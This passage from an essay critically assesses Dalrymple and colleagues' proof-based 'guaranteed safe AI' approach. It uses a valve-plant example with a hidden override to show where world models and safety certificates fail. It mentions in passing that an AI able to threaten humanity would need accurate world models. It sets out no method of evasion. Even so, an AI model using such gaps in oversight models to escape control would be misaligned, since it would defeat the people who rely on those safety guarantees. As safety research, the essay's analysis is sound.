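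Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. One is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this bound is about 37% if ε = 0.001 and 99.9% if ε = 0.000001. The formula is sound, but someone has to supply ε. For the valves, ε depends on whether an override exists and how often someone uses it. Past frequencies are little help in predicting what a person searching for the override will do, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is inadequate against adversaries.

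Another answer is that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system that could seriously threaten humanity would need them to carry out complicated plans reliably. But such a system only needs a model that is accurate along the course it takes, whereas a safety proof has to rule out every dangerous plan, which requires a model that omits no relevant action. For example, the operator can open both valves by knowing about one override, but to prove that this can't happen, the modeller has to be sure the model includes every override.

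Their remaining answer is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right that this helps. Anyone who reads the valve model can see that it contains four actions and ask about a fifth, whereas a record of a thousand accident-free days gives a reader nothing comparable to question. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a sceptic who never claimed that tests give guarantees can accept the point and still doubt that an adequate model will exist.

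To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. This is the method of treating every move of another agent as an action. It needs no theory of human psychology, but it works only if the system stays safe whatever people do within that set. The valve system does not stay safe if operators may turn any valve by hand.

Work since 2024 has done more to make proofs easier to produce than to make trustworthy models easier to build. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the work of formal proof, and the Isabelle proofs that language models wrote for Traytel in 2026 fit that expectation. They also hoped that language models would write world models, and named predictive accuracy as a main difficulty. Tests of PDDL generation show great progress when the actions are given and the description is precise, but there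 is much less evidence of progress when the language model has to supply the actions itself.

Defenders of the approach also reply that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, instead of having to verify the world as they find it. The valve plant with a gateway and no override is one such system. Its certificate is good evidence of safety while the plant stays as designed, but not once a technician fits a bypass during a repair without recording it.
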